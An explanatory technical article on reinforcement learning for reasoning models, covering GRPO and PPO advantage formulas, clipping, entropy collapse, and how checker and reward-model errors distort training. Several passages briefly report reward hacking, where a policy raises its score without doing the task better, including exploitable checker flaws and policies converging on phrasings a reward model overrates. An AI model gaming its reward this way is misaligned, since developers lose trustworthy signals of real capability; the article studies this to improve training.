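# Verifiable Rewards and Learned Reward Models in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning: How Reward Errors Distort Advantages and Entropy

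## How reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks turns a reward into an update

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a score called the reward rates the result, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Developers apply it to large language models already trained to predict text, either to make their answers more helpful or to make them better at multi-step reasoning problems, such as competition mathematics or programming. For reasoning, the model writes several solutions to one problem, some procedure scores each solution, and an optimisation algorithm changes the model's parameters so that solutions like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The algorithm has only the scores to indicate which solutions are correct, so an error in a score affects how the parameters are updated.

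In the older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network that developers train on human preferences. In *Tülu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues replaced that network with a program that checks the answer. They named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) and acknowledged that others had already done this for mathematics alone. The method spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi write that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

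### Policy, rollout and reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, set out how the usual vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits this process. The model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. A complete response is a trajectory, or rollout. For a prompt $q$ and a response $o$ with tokens $o_1, o_2, \ldots$, the policy gives the response the probability

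$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}).$$

The environment is deterministic. Adding a token to the text gives the next state, and the rollout ends when the model emits a stop token or reaches its length limit. All randomness after the prompt comes from the policy's sampling.

The reward $r(q, o)$ is a single number for the whole response, normally assigned only at the end. Training aims to raise its average over prompts and sampled responses. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University built around Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. In each round, the system samples 16 responses to each of 512 mathematics prompts, then uses these 8,192 rollouts for 16 successive parameter updates before sampling again.

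### From reward to advantage

The basic recipe for the update is the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write its estimator as an average over sampled steps,

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,\hat A_t\right].$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token $o_t$ more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ multiplies this term and estimates how much better the result is with this token than the policy's usual result from the same point. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the advantage's size.

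"Usual performance" is the baseline. Without it, updates would be weighted by the raw reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers would then contribute nothing, and correct answers to trivial problems would count as much as correct answers to hard ones. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its average. Algorithms differ mainly in how they get this baseline.

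Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, learns it. A second network $V$, the value network, predicts the future reward from each state. The common estimator, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the surprises along the rest of the response:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

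The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1 and discount later terms. If both equal 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the sum reduces to $r - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the value network's prediction at that token. Tokens in the same response can therefore get different advantages. When the answer is wrong, the advantage is close to zero at tokens where the network already predicted failure.

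Lambert and colleagues, who used PPO, got a higher score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when they initialized the value network from a general-purpose reward model than when they initialized it from the language model they were about to train. But a value network takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's earlier report on mathematical models, notes that it is typically about as large as the policy, and that a reward at the last token alone makes it hard to train a value network that is accurate at every token.

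The alternative in that report is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. This assigns credit coarsely, since a solution that is correct for two pages but has an error in the last line gets a negative advantage on every token.

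### One group of eight answers

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and two of the answers are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they must. (Code that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation gets 0.463, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

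Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general formula for GRPO's advantages when rewards are binary. If a share $p$ of the responses succeed, each correct response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The advantage is larger in magnitude for rarer outcomes, so GRPO strongly reinforces the few successes on a hard problem and penalizes the few failures on an easy one just as strongly.

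The last two columns of the table drop the division by the standard deviation.

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO, correct answer | GRPO, wrong answer | Reward minus mean, correct | Reward minus mean, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
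| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantages in the GRPO columns, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. *DAPO* uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but with two correct answers out of eight, the advantages are still +1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones.

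The top and bottom rows show groups in which all eight rewards are equal. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient, whether the policy solved it every time or never. Such groups are common. For example, a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two-thirds of groups.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often this happens in training with groups of eight. Hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts the study classes as learnable and 5.26 for easy ones. Hard prompts fell behind in those runs because they seldom produced a mixed group. When they did, dividing by the standard deviation scaled up their updates by about 17% more than those of easy prompts.

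### Limits on the update: clipping and the KL penalty

Sampling is slow, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO tracks the drift with a probability ratio for each token,

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that did the sampling. It then maximises a clipped objective:

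$$\min\left(w_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{clip}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{clip}})\,\hat A_t\right).$$

With the usual $\varepsilon_{\text{clip}} = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once that probability has risen by 20%. The same applies to lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. Changes in the wrong direction aren't clipped, so the objective still corrects them. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with neither clipping nor any penalty averaged −0.39 because it ended up far worse than random on one task.

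GRPO keeps PPO's clipping unchanged. Its effect depends on the number of updates per batch. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, so clipping had no effect in the original *DeepSeekMath* runs, which made a single update after each round of sampling.

A second restraint holds the policy near a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities on the policy's own responses:

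$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}\right].$$

Training subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, as a penalty. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so it becomes part of the advantage. GRPO adds it directly to the loss, so the advantage doesn't include it. In a GRPO run with a KL penalty, a prompt whose eight responses all receive the same reward can therefore still change the parameters, but only by moving the policy back towards the reference.

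Many recent reasoning recipes set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty is useful in RLHF because it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, but that a rule-based checker has no training distribution to stay close to. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also omits it, on the ground that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or counterproductive.

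Lambert and colleagues found that with rule-based rewards and a weak penalty, their models drifted further from the starting point, and average scores across the whole benchmark suite usually fell as the drift increased. Some of that decline may be ordinary forgetting of skills that the training prompts did not exercise. Still, over-training on a reward can damage a model even when the checker is exact.

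### Policy entropy

The policy also changes in how varied its output is. Policy entropy measures this. At one position, with $p_v$ for the probability of token $v$ in the vocabulary,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

and researchers average it over the positions in sampled responses. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. A 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the quantity as a proxy for the diversity of reasoning paths that a model can sample, and notes that it generally falls as a model trains to convergence.

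A fast early fall in entropy is called entropy collapse. *DAPO* reports that in its first GRPO runs entropy dropped quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. Such responses tend to earn identical rewards, which make the group's advantages zero and so produce no gradient.

The same report attributes part of the problem to clipping. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the upper bound removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token at 0.9, the bound is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound therefore restricts the unlikely tokens that would have widened the search. As an optional remedy, PPO's objective can include a bonus for high entropy.

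Two revisions of GRPO are common in the experimental literature. Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, no longer divides by the standard deviation or averages the loss over each response's length. DAPO keeps that division but raises the upper clip bound to 0.28. It also replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong with new ones, averages the loss over all tokens in a group, and softens the penalty for overlong responses.

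Each change addresses a specific problem. Dividing by length gives each token of a long wrong answer a smaller penalty, so GRPO tends to favour longer wrong answers over shorter ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose sampled answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. In the table, one correct answer in eight yields a total positive advantage of 2.65, about two thirds of the 4 from an even split. Without the division, the figures are 0.875 and 2, a ratio of less than half. DAPO's full set of changes raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%. Replacing the uniform groups added the last eight points, but the developers introduced the changes one after another, so the measured contribution of each depends on the order.

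### Where the reward comes from

Nothing in these formulas depends on what produced $r$. For reasoning tasks there are three usual sources.

A program can compute a verifiable reward by comparing a final answer with a key, running code against tests or checking a stated constraint such as a word limit. Even comparing an answer with a key involves choices. For GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues extract the last number in the response and compare it with the key. For the harder MATH problems, they look for the answer in several places because models often ignored the requested format. *DAPO* changed the problems instead. Where an answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a+b+c$, so that the checker only had to compare integers.

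A model judge is a language model that evaluates whether a response is correct or meets some criterion, with or without a reference answer. Its output is often a yes or no, which enters the advantage formula exactly as a program's output would.

A learned reward model is a network that gives each response a score, usually a real number. Developers typically train it on comparisons between responses to the same question. GRPO was first used with this kind of reward. *DeepSeekMath* scored 64 responses per question with a reward model whose training labels came from checking answers by rule. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps, so an update can make some tokens in a response more likely and others less likely.

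### Describing a reward that is wrong

The reward a response receives can differ from the one the designer intended. Gupta and Joshi write $r^*$ for the intended reward, usually 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde r$ for the reward that the checker gives. Whether a reward counts as an error depends on how the designer defines $r^*$. For example, rewarding a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning is an error if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer cares only about answers.

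With a binary reward there are two ways to go wrong:

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

The false positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Then a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, a gap of 0.7. In general the gap is

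$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

known as Youden's index. A perfect checker has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more than right ones. With errors that depend on nothing except correctness, $J$ is also the factor by which the expected difference between right and wrong shrinks before GRPO normalises it. These rates need a yes-or-no reward. A learned model's real-valued score has no $\rho^+$ until someone chooses a threshold.

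Two checkers with the same $J$ can still differ in whether their errors are random or systematic, which the rates do not measure. Following a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, it is independent of the prompt and the response. A checker that flips each verdict with probability 0.1 makes random errors. An error tied to particular prompts, such as one caused by a wrong entry in the answer key, is not random. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. For example, a checker that rejects "1/2" because the key has "0.5" makes the same mistake every time the policy writes a fraction. The policy can learn to avoid that mistake by writing decimals, but it cannot learn to avoid random errors.

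Systematic false positives, where some feature of a wrong response gets it accepted, are more troubling. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the policy as well as the checker. If a checker accepts any response containing a certain odd phrase, but the policy never writes the phrase, the measured $\rho^+$ is zero and the flaw has no effect on training. If the phrase appears in one of eight wrong answers in a group and the checker rejects the other seven, every token in the accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

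## Why studies of training dynamics use exact-match and test-pass rewards

Researchers who study training dynamics track quantities such as reward, advantage and entropy during a run and try to explain why they change. A change can come from the update rule, including the advantage formula and clipping, from a real improvement in the policy, or from the scorer, whose accuracy may shift as the policy's outputs change. To rule out the scorer, researchers usually use mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems with tests, which a fixed program can score with almost no errors.

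### How a shifting scorer can look like learning

If the policy solves a share $p$ of its problems, the average observed reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = \rho^+ + Jp.$$

Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability $p = 0.4$, and the checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 15% of correct ones because of their formatting. The average reward is 0.34. If the policy learns the expected format during training and the rejection rate falls to 5%, the average reward rises to 0.38, although the policy solves no more problems than before.

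The checker stayed the same in this example, but its error rates changed because they are averages over the policy's outputs, and those outputs changed. The checker therefore has to be both fixed and nearly correct on everything the policy is likely to produce. If both error rates stay below 1% throughout training, the average reward stays within one percentage point of the true success rate.

A learned reward model makes training dynamics harder to interpret because its accuracy depends on how closely the policy's responses resemble its training data, and those responses change during training. If the reward model overrates a certain phrasing, the policy converges on it and entropy falls. Entropy also falls when the optimiser concentrates probability on a few correct solutions, so researchers can't tell from the entropy curve alone which has happened.

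With exact checking, the average training reward is the accuracy on the training prompts, so researchers can compare it directly with accuracy on a test set. They can't convert a rise in a learned reward model's average score, say from 1.3 to 2.1, into a change in accuracy. Exact checking also lets other researchers rescore stored responses and get identical rewards, if they have the same checker version and answer key. Code tests with time limits are a partial exception, because a correct program can time out on a slow machine.

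In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on MATH, giving a reward of 1 when the final answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. They compared the model at the start with the model after 240 steps. Positive advantages had shrunk towards zero, while the few remaining failures carried large negative ones. Because the reward was an answer match, they could trace this to rising accuracy and the advantage formula, under which a correct answer in a mostly correct group gets only a small advantage. If a model judge had assigned the rewards, the groups could also have filled with passing answers because the judge accepted more of the policy's later style.

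Even with exact rewards, researchers still have to separate the effects of the optimiser from those of the policy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by making the reward random, so that it carries no information about the response. Under the paper's stated conditions, the lower clipping bound then raises entropy and the upper bound reduces it. Zhou and colleagues found that confidence rose towards 100% for both correct and incorrect answers, but they attribute part of that rise to the lower bound, because it stops training from further reducing the probability of penalised tokens. The two explanations seem to imply opposite effects of the lower bound on entropy, so exact rewards have narrowed this dispute but not settled it.

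### The reasons researchers give

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the best-known explanation for the choice of reward, and its reasons are mostly practical. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps. In large-scale training, it had found them prone to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model would also have used more compute and complicated the pipeline. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 keeps both reasons. DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general requests, where a program can't check helpfulness.

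Those were engineering decisions, made in early 2025 to get a good model. But hacking also matters for experiments, because a hacked reward model is an extreme case of a scorer whose accuracy changes during the run.

*EFRame* (2025), which proposes changes to how GRPO explores and reuses samples, gives a more technical reason for using binary rewards whenever possible. Developers often add a small bonus for brevity or correct formatting to the correctness reward. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the bonus varies, and GRPO scales it up by dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight wrong answers earn a bonus of 0.1 for being short, each of those two gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer would get in a group of two correct and six wrong answers. With a correctness reward alone, all eight would have an advantage of zero.

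*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the study of entropy that others most often build on. It aims to overcome the collapse of policy entropy, which it describes as a major obstacle to scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open checkpoints from four model families with three algorithms, without a KL penalty. Maths and code suit a comparison on that scale because the same check applies to every model. The paper also derives the change in entropy from the advantages, so a drifting scorer would have added another source of change in entropy.

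In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) study training side effects, such as overconfidence, under verifiable rewards because checkable objectives and open models make the effects easy to measure. They note that these effects also occur after RLHF and after supervised training on reasoning examples.

### Advantage errors that remain when every reward is correct

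With correct binary rewards, GRPO always gets the sign of the advantage right in a group that contains both correct and wrong answers. The group's mean reward lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every correct answer is above it and every wrong answer is below it. This does not guarantee that the size of the advantage is right.

If a policy solves a problem 25% of the time, a correct answer would get an advantage of +1.73 when computed from that exact success rate. A group of eight answers matches that rate, with exactly two correct, only 31% of the time. In 27% of groups, one answer is correct and gets +2.65. In another 21%, three are correct and each gets +1.29. The same solution can therefore get twice as much weight in one group as in another, depending on the other answers sampled with it.

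*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this sampling error by drawing 128 responses to each of 80 training tasks, taking their mean reward as the true baseline, and repeatedly drawing groups of eight from the same responses. GRPO's baseline fell below the true mean in nearly half of the groups, which inflated every advantage in them. Any unbiased average would fall below the mean about as often, and in the other half the advantages were too low. The measurement therefore shows noise, and the harm must come from how training responds to it. Garg and colleagues argue that overestimates do more damage because they lead the policy to commit too early.

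In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider only mixed groups, the ones that produce an update. They prove that in these groups the reward-minus-mean advantage is too low on average for prompts the policy solves less than half the time, and too high for easier prompts. For example, a mixed group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. If the policy's true success rate is below 0.125, the group mean always exceeds it, which makes the advantage too low. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

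How much this matters depends on whether groups with identical rewards are counted. With eight responses per group and a success rate of 10%, the baseline averages 0.176 in mixed groups, but 43% of all groups contain no correct answer and contribute an advantage of zero. Over all groups, a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.7875 against a true value of 0.9, and a wrong one gets −0.0875 against −0.1. Both averages are exactly seven-eighths of the true value because each response's own reward is included in its baseline. Yang and colleagues state that the error averages to zero when no groups are excluded. Their remedy, which gives hard prompts more weight, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, but it looks more like a shift in emphasis between prompts than a correction of a biased average.

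GRPO's division by the standard deviation is one such change of emphasis. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, when groups are very large, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under GRPO, a small gain in success rate therefore counts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a problem solved half the time and 4.6 for one solved 5% of the time. Researchers can derive this because $p$ is the only unknown when the reward is binary.

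#### CoRPO and graded rewards

When a program gives partial credit, the sign of an advantage is no longer guaranteed to match whether the response was correct. Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to rate two candidate solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect. A program compared the ratings with the known labels and gave a reward of 1 or 0.5 if the model rated the correct solution higher, and −1 or −2 if it did not. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so an incorrect response with a reward of −1 got an advantage of +0.125. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of responses were incorrect but still received a positive advantage.

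CoRPO prevents failed responses from having positive advantages by never letting the baseline fall below a correctness threshold, here zero. The table compares average accuracy over 16 samples.

| Training task | Test task | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO scores about 1.5 points lower on the task it trained on and 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on the other. The transfer result is suggestive but small, and it doesn't show which error mattered, because raising the baseline both removes the positive advantages of failed responses and deliberately makes other advantages too low.

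#### Correct answers reached by guessing

A policy can also earn a reward by reaching the right answer without solving the problem. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) starts from Mroueh's formula for the advantage of a correct answer, which becomes $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ for a group with $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong answers. One correct answer among 16 gets $\sqrt{15} = 3.87$, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. The large weight makes sense if the one correct answer comes from good reasoning that the policy rarely produces. On a four-option question, however, random guessing produces four correct answers in 16 on average. If the policy can reason its way to the answer 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, its success rate is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.325$, and less than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning. GRPO reinforces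 the correct guesses as strongly as the reasoned answers. If the goal is valid reasoning, those guesses are false positives, even with a perfect answer key.

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem also affects ordinary mathematics data. Of the 7,399 MATH training problems they could parse, they classify 56% as having answers from a small set, such as integers between −10 and 10. Answering "2" to every problem scores 2.69%. They also report 20.6% for picking uniformly from the ten most common answers. That figure must be the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten, because guessing at random among ten fixed answers can't be more accurate than always giving the best of them. The accuracy of such guessing is therefore about 2%. Blind guessing is a minor factor on MATH, although a policy that can narrow down the plausible answers would do better.

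Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage and scales the penalties so that the advantages in each group still sum to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with 16 responses per problem for up to 1,000 steps, and compared the best checkpoint from each method. SignBalance averaged 36.6% across eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. The gains were concentrated in multiple-choice tests such as SAT-Math, where SignBalance scored 71.9% and GRPO 65.6%. On MATH-500, SignBalance scored 53.6%, below GRPO's 56.6%. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, the average gain was one point.

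The pattern fits the proposed explanation, but DAPO's results do not. DAPO keeps the count-dependent advantage that supposedly causes the problem, yet it matched SignBalance on SAT-Math and beat it on two of the other three multiple-choice tests. The SAT-Math gap also amounts to only four answers in 64. Something other than guessing may explain much of the improvement.

### What the comparison also needs

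To separate training dynamics from reward error, the checker must have low error on the policy's own outputs, at the end of training as well as the beginning. A checker validated on another model's answers may not meet this condition. Even a checker with low average error can wrongly accept responses that contain a particular pattern, and a pattern too rare to appear in a sample at step 0 can be common by step 500 if training has reinforced it. Researchers can look for such patterns by having a person or an independent checker grade accepted responses from several points in the run.

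Even with a perfect reward, the final comparison can mislead. Tu and colleagues argue that many reported gains from RLVR mix real improvement with three confounds: unequal sampling budgets, models attempting an answer more often, and test problems that were already in the training data.

Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so it rises with the number of samples. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a pass@16 of 81%. If a trained model is scored over many samples and its base model on only one, the difference between their scores includes the benefit of extra attempts as well as any effect of training. Comparisons between training methods should also account for the number of samples used in training. DAPO replaces groups in which every answer receives the same reward, so it can use more samples per update than plain GRPO.

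To test how far reported scores depend on such choices, Tu and colleagues re-evaluated published models with a shared checker, a common family of prompts and matched sampling settings, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. These are their results on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | Reported | Re-evaluated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% | −15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% | −7.9 |
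| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6% | 66.5% | −6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% | −4.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 48.1% | 45.6% | −2.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% | −1.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% | +1.6 |

The pattern is less one-sided across all the benchmarks, where eight of the 14 scores came out lower than reported and six higher. On the AIME, random seeds and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points, so several of these differences could be noise. Because the comparison is between two scores for the same trained model, it measures sensitivity to evaluation settings, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, and can't establish how much of each model's gain over its base is real.

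An exact-match reward gives "I don't know" and a wrong answer the same zero, so models trained with it naturally answer more often. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%, respectively. A benchmark that counts unanswered questions as wrong would still credit the second model for every lucky answer to the extra questions it attempted. But a model given only supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs left 76 unanswered, so verifiable rewards are not the only cause.

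Tu and colleagues show that some Qwen models can complete older benchmark problems from a partial statement, a sign of contamination. They recommend including at least one test set that shows no sign of this, using at least three random seeds, and plotting accuracy against the number of samples with the same settings for the base and trained models.

### Tasks without a checker

Exact-match and test-pass rewards keep experiments clean but restrict them to a narrow set of tasks. No program can fully check whether a refusal was appropriate, a long essay is coherent or a conversation achieved its purpose. Tu and colleagues limit their findings to maths, code and structured question answering, and warn that the results may not apply to agents, tool use or tasks with images.

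Some results depend on the type of reward. For example, the guarantee about the sign of the advantage needs a correct binary reward, but most learned reward models give graded scores.

Transfer is uncertain even between tasks that programs can check. Tu and colleagues point to IFBench, which tests models on 58 output constraints that differ from the usual training constraints. Models tend to overfit the small set of constraints they trained on and struggle with new ones, although reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved performance on the new constraints.

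## What errors checkers, tests and model judges make

Programs make mistakes even on the tasks they can check. Most answer checkers err by rejecting correct answers. Small test suites err by accepting wrong programs, and most model judges also tend to accept wrong answers. Each pattern has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the error depends less on the type of checker than on what it compares and who built it.

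### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by removing differences that don't matter (such as extra spaces), and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer.

Suppose a response ends with 1/2 and the answer key has 0.5. An extraction rule that takes the last number in the response, which works when all answers are whole numbers, may return 2. Even if extraction succeeds, a checker that compares strings gives a reward of 0, because "1/2" and "0.5" don't match even after spaces are removed. A numerical test converts both to 0.5 and accepts the answer. A symbolic test also accepts it, because the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. But numerical tests need a tolerance. A test with a relative tolerance of 0.01% rejects 0.33 when the key is 1/3, and whether that is an error depends on the precision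 the designer wanted.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four checker configurations, two of which are settings of Math-Verify, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop or using a different command for the same fraction in LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write mathematics. The rewritten answers are correct by construction, so nobody had to judge them and every rejection is a false negative. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle.

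| Configuration | Rewrites scored | Returned a verdict | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath's code lineage | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic tests | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% |

The cascade accepted every rewrite on which it reached a verdict. All its failures were parsing errors, which matter just as much in training if the surrounding code assigns a reward of 0 to a missing verdict.

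The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. About a quarter of the rewrites are in forms that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to handle, so the figure partly reflects using that setting outside its scope, which is an easy mistake for a developer to make. Trivial problems with whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the in-scope failures for the LaTeX setting and 74.1% for the plain-expression setting. Both settings rejected a correctly written one-half when a full stop followed it.

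Extraction varies even more. Models often put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the LaTeX setting accepted 75.1% of boxed answers while the string normaliser accepted none. Xin doesn't count the second result as a defect, because the normaliser is meant to run after another program has removed the box. A training pipeline that used the normaliser alone would reject every boxed answer.

Answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but the cascade predictably accepts off-by-one errors when the reference answer is large. It allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is a margin of 1 for a reference answer of 10,000, so it accepts 10,001. In the audit, it accepted no off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or above. The average acceptance rate of 16.0% therefore depends on the mix of large and small reference answers in the test.

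#### How often a model's correct answers are rejected

Xin's acceptance rates are not estimates of $1-\rho^-$, because a policy doesn't write every variant equally often. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined real responses. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered each of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math four times. Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. Two larger language models both judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers checked a random 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

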